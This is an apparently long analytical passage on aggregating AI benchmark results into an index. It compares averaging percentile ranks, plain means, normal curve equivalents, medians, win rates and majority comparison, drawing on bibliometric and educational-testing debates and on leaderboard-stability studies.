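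The width of a model's rank interval depends on what counts as a separate observation. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) analysed 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. Each model had a single clear rank when the analysis treated every answer as a separate observation, but when it treated the subjects as a sample of possible subjects, some of the intervals overlapped and three models could have been fourth. On virology alone, almost all the models were indistinguishable, yet percentile ranks would still spread them across the whole scale.

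*TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests of AI agents from records of their real use, compares nine models on 107 tests. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 33.5%, 4.2 points ahead of the next model, a significant difference. The models in second to fifth place scored between 27.2% and 29.3%, and the differences between neighbours were not significant. Percentile ranks would put those four at 83, 72, 61 and 50. The leader's 4.2-point margin would become 11 percentile points, the same as the 0.1-point gap between third and fourth place.

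*TraceDance* computes its intervals by resampling the 107 tests 5,000 times and reranking the models each time. An index builder could recalculate every percentile the same way. But such intervals can be too narrow for evenly matched models. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with tied models, resampled intervals contained the true rank only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals from pairwise tests.

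Arena, the voting leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, publishes a "rank spread" next to each model's rank. It uses a simpler rule, under which one model is clearly above another only if their confidence intervals do not overlap. This is stricter than testing the difference directly. On the 200-question test, two models scoring about 80% would have to be 11 points apart for one to count as clearly above the other.

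In November 2026, a model from Moonshot was 24th on Arena's text leaderboard, with a rating of 1485 ± 10 and a rank spread of 9 to 50. Among the 427 entries that Arena listed on 22 November, those ranks correspond to percentiles from 88 to 98. If the reference set were only the top 50, the percentiles would range from 1 to 83. Including hundreds of old, weak models makes the percentile look precise but does not help anyone choose between the leading models.

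### Several entries for one model

Some of those 427 entries are versions of the same model. Claude Opus 4.6 was 7th at high effort, a setting that makes it reason for longer, and 13th without that setting. Two versions of Llama 3.1 405B, which store the model's numbers at different precision, were 252nd and 255th. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists more entries added at specific effort settings, such as Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort and GPT-6 Astra at maximum.

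Each entry counts as a member of the reference set, so extra versions of one model change other models' percentiles. If the five models that scored 30, 50, 55, 60 and 90 are joined by two lower effort settings of the fourth model, with scores of 56 and 58, the model with 55 drops from the 50th percentile to the 36th, and the one with 60 rises from the 70th to the 79th. The gap between them grows from 20 to 43 percentile points, although neither score has changed. A developer could gain from this by submitting more versions of a model.

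The simplest remedy is to allow one entry per model and fix the effort setting in advance. Picking each model's best result afterwards favours developers who submit many versions, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. However, using a single setting discards information, since extra effort can improve a model's results and raise its cost.

A builder who wants to keep all the settings can count each one as a fraction of a model in the reference set, which is a third for each of the three settings in the example. An entry's percentile is then the share of the total weight below it plus half the share at its own score. The model with 55 returns to the 50th percentile, and the three settings get 63, 70 and 77, which average to 70, the fourth model's original percentile. The other models keep their exact original percentiles only if none of them scores between the settings.

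To weight the models, the builder must also decide what counts as one model. Two effort settings of Claude Opus 4.6 should count as one, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are separate releases that a user might want to compare. The builder should write down the rule when fixing the reference set, before seeing which models benefit.

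## Averaging the percentile ranks, and what is lost

A model's average percentile is the sum of its percentile ranks divided by the number of benchmarks it was tested on. The table shows this average for the five models used earlier to illustrate hidden weighting, with their scores in brackets.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Average percentile | Plain mean of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
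| Model A | 70 (95) | 90 (60) | 70 (90) | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| Model B | 90 (96) | 70 (20) | 90 (91) | 83.3 | 69.0 |
| Model C | 50 (94) | 50 (18) | 50 (89) | 50.0 | 67.0 |
| Model D | 30 (93) | 30 (10) | 30 (88) | 30.0 | 63.7 |
| Model E | 10 (80) | 10 (2) | 10 (70) | 10.0 | 50.7 |

The plain mean puts A almost 13 points ahead of B, while the average percentile puts B almost 7 points ahead of A. With five models, each place in the ranking equals 20 percentile points on every benchmark. B's one-point leads on two benchmarks give it a total of 40 percentile points over A, while A's 40-point lead on benchmark 2 gives it only 20 over B. A could score anything from 21 to 100 on benchmark 2 without changing either model's average percentile. Models B and C are two points apart on every benchmark, yet their average percentiles differ by 33 points.

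### When two small leads should outweigh a large one

B's first place depends on a few questions. If benchmark 1 has 500 questions, B got 480 right and A got 475. With five more correct answers, A would tie with B on that benchmark and in the index, and with six more it would lead in both. Even if the two models were equally good at the material in benchmarks 1 and 3, B would score higher on both about one time in four.

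A still has the advantage if we compare errors instead of percentage points, which is arguably fairer because points near the top of a scale are harder to gain. B makes a fifth fewer errors than A on benchmark 1 and a tenth fewer on benchmark 3, but A makes half as many errors as B on benchmark 2. The average percentile therefore gives the wrong answer here for someone who wants to know which model is more capable overall.

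Averaging percentile ranks is easier to defend if the size of A's lead means little. Perhaps A's developer trained it on leaked questions from benchmark 2, or the other models lost marks there for putting their answers in the wrong format. Ranking limits the effect of such an error to a few places. An index builder who suspects one should still investigate it or drop the benchmark, because a model that comes first through leaked questions still gets full credit for first place.

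A second defence is that some users only care which model wins. If someone enters a model in contests where the best entry takes the whole prize, a one-point lead is worth as much as a 40-point lead, provided it is repeatable.

Small leads also become better evidence when there are many of them. If two equally good models were compared on 30 unrelated benchmarks, a given model would win 20 or more only about 5% of the time. Winning two out of three is the same proportion but is very weak evidence. Real benchmarks overlap in what they test, so 20 wins out of 30 would be weaker evidence than that calculation suggests.

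### The dispute over averaging citation percentiles

Bibliometricians have had a similar argument since 2011, when Leydesdorff and colleagues tried the average percentile on seven scientists at the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam. Scientist 1 came first on a measure like the MNCS that used journals as reference sets. Three of their 23 papers were in the top 1% of their reference sets, and none of the other six scientists had any. But seven of the 23 were in the bottom half, and Scientist 1 fell to fourth on the average percentile, with 61 against the new leader's 70. The gap between those two scores was about as large as its standard error, so the data do not really settle which scientist should rank higher.

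Leydesdorff and colleagues also sorted the papers into six classes, scored from one point for the bottom half to six for the top 1%. Scientist 1 again ranked first. A paper in the 78th percentile counts as much as six papers in the 13th if every percentile has its own weight, but only as much as three under the six-class scheme. The researchers acknowledge that choosing either scheme is a value judgement.

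Averaging can penalise productive scientists, so the paper also reports totals. Scientist 6, who had 65 papers and ranked sixth on the average percentile, came first on the total. An AI index that summed percentile ranks would similarly reward developers for entering more benchmarks.

Bornmann and Williams support averaging because it uses the whole citation distribution. They calculated national averages for 4.4 million articles published from 2000 to 2005, weighting each article's percentile ranks by the size of its fields and dividing international articles between countries. The United States averaged 57.70, Switzerland 57.67 and China 44.59. Changing the percentile formula to count only papers with fewer citations than the article being ranked reversed the small gap between the United States and Switzerland, putting Switzerland ahead by 55.0 to 54.4.

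*A field- and time-normalized Bayesian approach to measuring the impact* (2024) cites a 2019 comparison by Dunaiski and Visser, who found that scores based on percentiles were less affected by field and time biases than scores based on means. This is a reason to normalise papers by percentile, but it doesn't settle whether to average the resulting percentile ranks.

In a 2015 passage that Donner quotes, Zhang, Cheng and Liu argued that summing or averaging percentile ranks is inappropriate because they compress an unlimited range of citations into a limited, unequally spaced scale. *The misuse of the nonlinear field normalization method* (2023) takes the same position.

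*How large is the error effect when summing or averaging nonlinear field* (2025) tried to measure the error by comparing normalised scores with raw citation counts for universities in physics, chemistry, engineering, and economics and business. The percentile scores were widely scattered relative to the raw counts, slightly more so for averages than for totals. But this test favours mean-based scores. Dividing the citation counts of all papers from one field and year by the same mean keeps the universities in the same order, so their scores are bound to agree with the raw counts. The scatter shows that averaging percentiles gives different results from averaging citations, which is what supporters of percentiles intend.

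### Donner's examples

Donner makes the most detailed case against averaging, starting with two invented sets of ten papers.

| | Citations of the ten papers | Total | Median | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 6, 66, 81 | 158 | 1 | 49 |
| Set B | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 9, 17 | 48 | 3 | 64 |

Set A has more than three times as many citations as set B but a lower average percentile, which Donner calls "a very contradictory result". (The two averages come from the i/n formula. Hazen's would give 42 and 58, a slightly wider gap.)

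Whether the result is contradictory depends on what the indicator should measure. Donner says the examples concern typical impact, and the typical paper in set B has more citations than the one in set A. If someone drew one paper at random from each set, the paper from B would have more citations 66% of the time, counting ties as half. In a note, Donner concedes that the argument assumes the spread of citations does not matter, so that three papers with 0, 0 and 15 citations are worth the same as three with 5 each. Donner adds that bibliometricians do not agree on this.

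The second example is a simulated field of 13,000 papers, including 1,000 from each of three research units. The strongest unit has 6.5 times as many citations as the weakest, but its average percentile is only 1.9 times as high (63.4 against 32.9). Donner drew the citations from distributions with medians of 2 and 13, so typical papers also differ by a factor of 6.5, and the objection does not depend on a few famous papers. The average percentile ranks the units correctly but understates the gap between them. It could not have shown the real ratio, because the scale ends at 100, which is only about three times 32.9. Likewise, an index builder should not describe a model with an average percentile of 80 as twice as capable as one with 40.

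In the third example, two units each publish 100 papers in each of two fields. Unit A has an MNCS of 0.85 and unit B has 1.76, but A has the higher average percentile, 62.6 to B's 57.2. Donner presents this as a failure of percentile ranks and notes that B's advantage comes from one very highly cited paper. That paper received 4,333 of the 5,861 citations to B's 200 papers. Without it, B's MNCS would drop to about 0.65 and A's would rise to about 0.99, so the MNCS would rank the units in the same order as the average percentile. The example repeats the Göttingen case on a smaller scale.

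Total citations are therefore a questionable standard for typical impact, but they at least have a common unit, whereas a point on one benchmark is not equivalent to a point on another. Model A's higher point total than model B's is thus not enough to defend the plain mean. The case for A rests on the size of its lead on benchmark 2, which is large by any reasonable measure.

In Donner's simulated field, percentile ranks distort citations most at the bottom and top. A paper's first citation raised it by 10.5 percentile points, while the 309-citation gap between the two most cited papers became a gap of less than 0.01 points. Percentile ranks compress the top of a citation distribution because highly cited papers are few and far apart. They can also shrink the leading model's advantage on a new, hard benchmark. But on a saturated benchmark, the leading models are crowded together, and percentile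 ranks stretch the differences between them. The five-model table contains both distortions, and both favour B over A.

### Whether percentile ranks can be averaged at all

Donner also argues that averaging percentile ranks is wrong in principle because they form an ordinal scale, on which only the order of values is meaningful. An average normally requires an interval scale, on which equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. Donner points out that letters of the alphabet also have an order, but nobody would conclude from 5 + 6 = 11 that E + F = K.

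Any numbers in the same order represent an ordinal scale equally well, but the choice of numbers may change which average is higher. Suppose one model has percentile ranks of 99, 50 and 50, and another has 70 on all three benchmarks. The first averages 66 and the second 70. Squaring all the percentile ranks preserves the order on each benchmark, but the first model now has the higher average, by 4,934 to 4,900.

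The best reply is that a percentile rank is also a proportion. It gives the share of the reference set that a model matches or beats, so each percentile point stands for 1% of that set anywhere on the scale. The squared numbers have no such meaning. The average of these proportions also has a clear meaning. If someone picks a benchmark at random, then a random member of its reference set, the average percentile is the chance that the model beats that member, counting ties (including the model's tie with itself) as half. This chance is 83.3% for model B and 76.7% for model A. Without the self-comparisons, the average becomes the mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins.

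Statisticians have long used the same idea for ordinal data. *Ridit Analysis and Its Use* describes comparing groups by their mean "ridit", a score that gives each response's position within a reference group. A group's mean ridit is the probability that a random member of that group scores higher than a random member of the reference group. Bornmann and Williams interpret their averages similarly, reporting that American articles did as well as or better than about 58% of comparable articles.

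This reply also answers Donner's argument that two percentile ranks of 90 cannot add up to 180 because the scale stops at 100. Pass rates also stop at 100%, but they can still be averaged. If 90% of a school's pupils pass mathematics and 90% pass English, the sum of 180% means nothing, but the average pass rate is 90%.

Leydesdorff and colleagues call percentile ranks an interval scale, and Donner says this is incorrect. The disagreement is largely about what the scale is meant to measure. Percentile ranks have equal intervals as a measure of how many papers a given paper beats, but as a measure of citations they give only the order. For an AI index, treating percentile ranks as proportions justifies saying that model B beats a larger share of its rivals than model A does, but not that B is more capable.

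The ordinal objection does not explain why B overtakes A. B has two first places and a second, while A has one first place and two seconds. Any system that awards more points for first than for second, however large the gap between them, will put B ahead if it awards the same points on every benchmark. The Borda count, a voting rule that awards a point for each rival beaten, is one such system. A loses because these systems treat a one-point lead on benchmark 1 the same as a 40-point lead on benchmark 2.

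### Normal curve equivalents

Educational testing has a well-known rule against averaging percentile ranks. The Pennsylvania Department of Education's *Making Sense of NCEs and Standard Errors* (2022) explains it with pupils' heights. A pupil at the 10th percentile has to grow about 1.5 inches to reach the 20th, but one at the 40th has to grow only about 0.75 inches to reach the 50th, because so many pupils are close to average height.

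*Summarizing Change in Test Scores* (Russell, 2000) gives an example in which averaging percentile ranks overstates a group's performance. Ten pupils had percentile ranks from 1 to 50 on a language test, with a mean of 27.2, but their mean score on the test's own scale was 159.3, which corresponds to about the 21st percentile. Averaging percentile ranks can also understate a result. In an example from the test publisher NWEA's *Can CGIs and CGPs be averaged aggregated or compared*, two pupils' growth is at the 50th and 99th percentiles, which average to about the 75th, but averaging the growth index behind those percentiles puts the pair at the 87th.

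The usual remedy is the normal curve equivalent, or NCE, which spaces out percentile ranks as if the underlying scores followed a bell curve. For each percentile rank, find z, the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a normal distribution has that percentage of its values below it. Then calculate:

NCE = 50 + 21.06 × z

The constant 21.06 makes the two scales agree at 1, 50 and 99. In between, they differ as follows.

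| Percentile rank | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCE | 23 | 39 | 50 | 61 | 77 | 99 |

On this scale, rising from the 90th to the 99th percentile adds 22 points, twice as many as rising from the 50th to the 70th. The model with percentile ranks of 99, 50 and 50 now averages 66, ahead of the model with three 70s, which averages 61. Averaging NCEs therefore rewards exceptional results more than averaging percentile ranks does.

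Normal curve equivalents (NCEs) do not help model A, however. Its NCEs average 66.4 and B's average 71.7, because the conversion uses only the ranks and so ignores the size of the 40-point lead. It replaces the real gaps between scores with the gaps that a normal distribution would have. Assuming a normal distribution may be reasonable for a test taken by thousands of pupils whose scores form a bell curve, but it is much harder to justify for a dozen AI models, especially when their scores are bunched near one end of the scale.

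NCEs also require some care with the percentile formula. Under i/n, the best model has a percentile rank of 100, for which z is infinite. Hazen's formula avoids this, but it gives the best of five models an NCE of 77 and the best of 50 an NCE of 99, so ranking first yields a much higher score in a large reference set.

Russell describes another remedy that suits AI indices better, which is to average the scores first and convert only the result to a percentile. A builder could put the benchmark scores on a common scale that keeps the distances between models, such as z-scores, average them, and then report each model's percentile among the composite results. Readers would still get an easily understood number, and A's large lead would count toward its average before the conversion discarded the size of that lead.

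### Averaging percentile ranks or taking the median

Schools and education departments do not always follow the rule against averaging. Many American states use student growth percentiles, which compare a pupil's latest test score with those of pupils who had similar past scores. To summarise a school's results, a state has to combine its pupils' percentiles. The New Jersey Department of Education's *Understanding Median Student Growth Percentiles* describes using medians, which avoid arithmetic on an ordinal scale. New York's education department (NYSED) uses the mean, and its *Reimagine Phase Accountability Indicator Fact Sheet* (2025) reinstates mean growth percentiles as a school accountability measure from the 2025–26 school year. NYSED interprets a school's mean of 70 as a proportion, saying that its students on average scored as high as or higher than 70% of similar students.

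Massachusetts switched from median to mean student growth percentiles in 2018. Massachusetts DESE's *Replacing Medians with Means When Summarizing MCAS Student Growth Percentiles* (2018) gives as one reason that every pupil should count. In its example, two schools each have ten pupils, marked from 1 to 9. In one school, four pupils get 1 and six get 5. In the other, six get 5 and four get 9. Both medians are 5, but the means are 3.4 and 6.6. School means also had a smaller standard deviation than school medians, 7.6 points against 10.9, which the paper interprets as greater stability. Part of the difference may simply reflect the tendency of means to lie closer to 50, which the paper also mentions.

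The switch drew on work by Castellano and Ho (2015), in *Practical Differences among Aggregate-Level Conditional Status Metrics*. They accept that percentile ranks generally lack equal intervals but argue that this should be judged by how people use the results. Strictly equal intervals are rare on any test scale, they note, and people average test scores anyway. In their simulations, medians of percentile ranks had errors about 1.6 times as large as means did. In theory, when groups do not really differ, the standard errors for a group of n pupils are:

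mean: 50 / √(3n)

median: 50 / √(n + 2)

In large groups, a median growth percentile needs three times as many pupils to be as precise as a mean. Castellano and Ho also stretched and squeezed the original test scores in several ways and found that school rankings based on mean growth percentiles changed less than rankings based on any other measure they compared.

In an AI index, benchmarks take the place of pupils. If a model's percentile ranks on nine unrelated benchmarks were random draws from the whole scale, the formulas would give a standard error of 9.6 points for the mean and 15.1 for the median. Most models' percentile ranks vary less than that, because a strong model tends to do well on many tests, but the mean should usually still be steadier than the median. The median is also worse for specialists. Model A's best result has no influence on its median percentile rank of 70, and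 B's lead over A grows from 7 points with the mean to 20 with the median. This counts against the median used by Nemmen's *LLM Rankings*, although a median protects better than a mean against an occasional corrupted score.

### Counting top results instead

Top-share indicators, such as the Leiden Ranking's top-10% share, avoid averaging percentile ranks. Donner accepts them because they only require sorting papers into two groups and dividing the number in one group by the total. They also discard information, but the loss is explicit and serves a specific purpose. Donner observes that when Waltman and colleagues preferred the top-10% share to the MNCS, they replaced a measure of average performance with a measure of high performance.

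The CWTS Leiden Ranking still uses this approach. Its *Indicators* (2025) lists the shares of a university's papers in the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 50% of about 4,500 fields. The ranking still calculates the MNCS but shows it only on the pages for individual universities.

Bornmann and Williams object that a threshold can hide large differences. They imagine one researcher whose papers range from just outside the top 10% down to the top 91%, and another whose papers all lie between the top 71% and the top 91%. The first has clearly done better, but both have a top-10% share of zero. The same problem would arise with mid-range AI models. A small model intended for phones might improve on every benchmark without reaching the top group on any of them.

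The AI equivalent would be the share of benchmarks on which a model is among the leaders. This measures how broad a model's strengths are, which an average can conceal. A model that leads on three benchmarks out of ten and does poorly on the rest may have the same average percentile as one that is mediocre on all ten, but the first would have a top share of 30% and the second a top share of zero.

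In the five-model table, the share of first places is 67% for B, 33% for A and zero for the others. With a threshold of the top two places, A and B both get 100%. The choice of threshold hardly mattered for the universities in the 2011/2012 Leiden Ranking, where Waltman and colleagues found correlations of 0.99 between the top-10% share and the shares for the top 5% and top 20%. Those shares were based on thousands of papers per university, and shares based on three benchmarks can't be as stable.

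The CWTS Leiden Ranking gives the example of a university with a top-10% share of 15.3%, which might range from 14.1% to 16.5% if its set of papers changed. If a model reaches the top group on three of ten benchmarks, a 95% confidence interval for its share runs from about 11% to 60%, treating the ten as a random sample of possible benchmarks. An index builder could publish the count, "in the top group on 3 of 10 benchmarks", so that readers can at least see how few benchmarks the share is based on.

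A fixed threshold would avoid comparisons with other models. The Leiden Ranking also reports how many papers have at least 10, 20, 50 or 100 citations, without adjusting for field. An AI index could report the share of benchmarks on which a model scores at least 50%. In the example, A would get 100% and the other four models 67% each. This gives A credit for the hard benchmark, but it cannot distinguish B from E, which is far weaker on all three benchmarks. The index would also need a different threshold for each benchmark unless 50% meant roughly the same thing on all of them.

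## Checking whether adding or removing models changes the ranking

A model's percentile rank depends on which other models were tested, so its average percentile can change whenever another model joins or leaves the leaderboard. This does little harm if all the averages move together, but two models can swap places even though neither has a new score. For now, we assume that every model has been tested on every benchmark, to keep this problem separate from that of missing results.

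### One ranking under three names

The average percentile, the mean win rate and the Borda count all put models in the same order. Suppose n models take k benchmarks. Let W be a model's total wins, with one point for each rival it beats on each benchmark and half a point for each tie. Then:

Borda count = W

mean win rate = W / (k × (n − 1))

average percentile = 100 × (W/k + 0.5) / n

The 0.5 in the last line is the half-point that Hazen's formula gives a model for tying with itself. Since n and k are the same for every model on the leaderboard, each measure increases linearly with W. In the five-model table, B has 11 of 12 possible wins, a win rate of 91.7%, and A has 10, a win rate of 83.3%.

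The match no longer holds if a leaderboard treats ties differently. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a shorter version of Stanford's HELM test suite, defines the win rate as the fraction of times a model gets a better score than another, so a tie earns nothing. Suppose five models take two benchmarks. On the first, model P ties for first place with three others and model Q comes last. On the second, Q comes first and P third. With half-points for ties, P leads by 4.5 to 4. If only outright wins count, Q leads by 4 to 3. Saturated benchmarks produce many ties, so an index builder should state how the index counts them.

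With that exception, research on any of the three measures applies to the other two. This helps because most studies of AI leaderboards examine the win rate or the Borda count.

### How two weaker models can change the leader

Now add two models, F and G, to the five.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Average percentile (five models) | Average percentile (seven models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
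| Model A | 95 | 60 | 90 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Model B | 96 | 20 | 91 | 83.3 | 78.6 |
| Model C | 94 | 18 | 89 | 50.0 | 54.8 |
| Model F | 85 | 40 | 75 | – | 50.0 |
| Model D | 93 | 10 | 88 | 30.0 | 40.5 |
| Model G | 84 | 30 | 74 | – | 35.7 |
| Model E | 80 | 2 | 70 | 10.0 | 7.1 |

A now leads B, though their benchmark scores haven't changed and neither new model comes close to first place. A gains six wins because it beats F and G on all three benchmarks. B beats them only on benchmarks 1 and 3, so it gains four and goes from one win ahead of A to one win behind. Adding only F would have tied A and B at 80.6.

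In general, a new model changes the gap between two others only on benchmarks where its score falls between theirs or equals one of them. F and G both fall between A and B on benchmark 2, where A and B are 40 points apart. Neither does on the other two benchmarks, where A and B are one point apart.

### Arrow's theorem and the condition that fails

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to AI by treating models as candidates and benchmarks as voters. Their version has four conditions:

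- No single benchmark dictates the final order.
- If every benchmark ranks one model above another, the index does too.
- The order of two models depends only on how the benchmarks rank those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- The method works for any combination of rankings, with at least three benchmarks and three models.

No method that uses only the rankings can meet all four conditions. The mean win rate and the average percentile meet every condition except independence. The theorem doesn't apply to a plain mean of scores, because it uses the scores themselves. Adding a model never changes the order of two others under a plain mean.

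F and G may not be irrelevant. With only the original five models, the rankings didn't show that A's lead on benchmark 2 was large. F and G score within that lead, so adding them makes the rankings reflect its size a little better, and the new order agrees with the plain mean. If the reference set has enough varied models, the number of models between two scores roughly measures the distance between them.

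That defence works only if the newcomers are a fair sample of models. Suppose B's developer also enters H, a slightly weaker version of B that scores 95.5, 19 and 90.5. B beats H on all three benchmarks and A beats H on one, so B retakes the lead by 18 wins to 17. But H is almost a copy of B, so it adds hardly any information about A or B.

### How unstable real leaderboards are

Arrow's theorem establishes that reversals are possible but not how common or how large they are. Zhang and Hardt tested eleven leaderboards that rank by win rate: one for code, three from HELM and seven from HEIM, a related suite for image generators. For each, they ranked the top 20% of models on their own. They then searched the other 80% for a group whose addition would disturb that order the most, and measured the largest move by any top model:

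maximum rank change = places moved / (number of top models − 1)

A value of 0 means no model moved, and 1 means a model moved from one end of the list to the other. More than half of the eleven leaderboards had a value of at least 0.5. On one of the image leaderboards, which automatically scores the beauty of pictures, about 40% of pairs of top models also changed order.

The image leaderboards have only 26 models each, so the top fifth is about five models and a value of 0.5 means a move of two places. On the HELM lists, which have about 13 top models, the same value would mean six places. The search was designed to find the group of models that disrupts the ranking most, so the models that happen to join a leaderboard would usually change it less. But the search is approximate and may have missed worse cases.

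Rankings tended to be less stable when the tests ranked the models more differently, with a correlation of 0.61. If every test ranked the models identically, adding a model could not reverse the order of any others. An index of five similar coding benchmarks would therefore be stable, but only because it would measure little more than a single one of them.

Zhang and Hardt found that leaderboards based on average scores are unstable too. Adding models doesn't change a plain mean, so they instead replaced some of each benchmark's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that benchmark but keeps their expected order. The maximum rank change reached 0.86 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, or about 85 places among 100 models, and 0.33 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests.

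The test allowed as little as 1% of a benchmark's answers to remain intact, which cuts that benchmark's influence on the average by a factor of about 100. The result is therefore mostly evidence that a plain mean depends on the weights of its benchmarks, which is the same hidden weighting problem. Even so, when at least half of the answers had to stay intact, the Open LLM Leaderboard's figure was still 0.45. The two sets of numbers measure different things, so comparing them would not show whether scores or ranks are more stable.

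### Reversals with speed and length in the ranking

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding one model can change the order of the models already ranked. They used HELM's results on the 57 subjects of MMLU. In each subject, they took the 15 most accurate models, ranked them separately on accuracy, running time and length of output, and averaged the three ranks. Adding one more model changed the order of at least one pair of the original 15 in 44 of the 57 subjects.

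In high school world history, the extra model was a version of Llama 2. It was less accurate than every other model, but faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Adding it moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and a subject counted if just one pair reversed, so a subject could be among the 44 out of 57 even if its ranking barely changed. Accuracy and speed also conflict more than two capability benchmarks usually do. Rankings from an index of capability alone should therefore change less, while an index that mixes capability with price or speed could show reversals about as often as this one.

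### Comparing models two at a time

Majority comparison avoids the problem. One model ranks above another if it does better on more of the benchmarks, and no third model can affect that. In the example, B stays ahead of A whichever models are added, because it does better on two of the three benchmarks. The method gives A's 40-point lead even less weight than the average percentile does.

It can also fail to produce a ranking at all. In MMLU's formal logic subject, the three measures rank three models as follows.

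| | Accuracy | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Middle | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Worst | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues searched every set of three measures out of six and found such a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

They identify three conditions, each of which rules out cycles. In the first, the models can be placed along a line so that each measure has one top-ranked model and, on either side of it, ranks models lower the further away they are. For example, the models might run from small to large, with speed peaking at the small end and accuracy further along. In the second, any group of models can be split into two parts so that each measure ranks all of one part above all of the other, though the measures may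 disagree about which part comes first. These two conditions require an odd number of measures. In the third, no two measures disagree about more than one pair of models.

Cycles can be absent even when all three conditions fail, so it is simpler to test for them directly. With three versions of accuracy as the measures, the majority order never had cycles. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it had none in 81% of cases. Cycles also became more common as models or measures were added. With three measures, the share of cases without cycles fell from 98% for sets of three models to 80% for sets of nine, and with four measures and nine models it was 58%. A builder with 50 models should therefore expect some cycles.

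Choosing one model may not require a full ranking. Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether some model beats every other. If none does, they report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. When seven older machine-learning methods were compared on 80 datasets, only 40 datasets gave a consistent ranking, but 61 had a method that beat all the others.

### How hard it is to rig each kind of ranking

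Win rates depend on which models are listed, but they resist manipulation by training on the tests. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) ask how many tests a developer would have to train a model on to put it in first place. They assume that training on a test gives the model a perfect score on it and changes nothing else. In voting theory, this corresponds to bribing voters (the tests) to move one candidate (the model) up their lists.

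In the five-model table, if model C trains on benchmark 2, its plain mean rises to 94.3 and it takes first place. Under the average percentile, the same cheating leaves it third, because a perfect score on benchmark 2 gives it only two more wins. C would have to train on two of the three benchmarks to come first under the average percentile.

The study calculated this number for every model on two real sets of tests. The table shows the median.

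| | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority comparison | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

BIG-Bench Hard is a set of reasoning tasks. On both sets, an average model would have to cheat on most of the tests to rank first by mean win rate.

Strong models are more likely than average ones to try to reach first place by training on the tests. Gordienko and colleagues also counted the models that could do so by training on five tests or fewer. On BIG-Bench Hard, that was 0.98% of models under the plain mean, 0.49% under the mean win rate and 0.33% under majority comparison. The win rate still does better than the mean here, but by much less than it does for average models, and majority comparison does best.

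The study also holds the list of models fixed. A developer who can enter near-copies, as B's developer did with H, can climb a win-rate leaderboard more easily that way than by training on 22 tests. So the resistance to cheating is an advantage only if the index builder controls which models are entered.

### Why HELM gave up the mean win rate

HELM has tried both approaches. Liang and colleagues considered it "dubious semantically" to average scores across its tests because the tests use different metrics. They chose the mean win rate for HELM Lite in December 2023, but admitted that a model's win rate depends on which other models are included and has no meaning in isolation.

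Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that the top two models on the original HELM leaderboard, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the leaderboard included Cohere Medium, a weaker model. The leaderboard compared 37 models on 16 groups of tests.

Perlitz and colleagues argue that this should be expected. Developers often release a model in several sizes with similar strengths, and the largest tends to do slightly better than the smaller versions on every test, while other developers' models beat those versions only on some. They add that someone could exploit this by submitting many slightly damaged copies of a model.

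In 2025, HELM Capabilities switched from win rates to mean scores. Gordienko and colleagues report that it did so because win rates depend on which models are included and are sensitive to small differences in scores. Later leaderboards from the same group, including Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), also report mean scores.

Switching from win rates to average scores brought back the problem that tests with a wider spread of scores have more influence on the ranking. HELM Long Context, which Stanford CRFM published in September 2025, averages five tests of how well models handle long texts. Scores range from 0.56 to 0.88 on one question-answering test, but only from 0.11 to 0.176 on a test of summarising novels, which is scored by word overlap. Differences in summarisation scores therefore have little effect on the average, and Llama 4 Scout ranked eighth overall despite scoring highest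 on that test.

MTEB, another well-known leaderboard, went the opposite way. It compares embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Zhang and Hardt listed it in 2024 among the benchmarks that average scores, and it has since adopted the Borda count. Neither choice is plainly wrong, but adding a model to MTEB can now change the order of the models already ranked.

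### Removing each model in turn

The basic check is to remove one model, recalculate the average percentiles of the rest, and compare their order with the original, repeating this for each model. An index builder should report how many pairs of models change order, how far any model moves in the ranking, and whether the top model changes. Indices based on min-max normalisation or z-scores need the same check because their scaling constants also depend on which models are tested.

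HELM Long Context is a convenient example because all 11 models in its table have scores on all five tests. The top five models have the following average percentiles, calculated from the published scores.

| | Mean score | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 88.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 68.2 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 63.6 |

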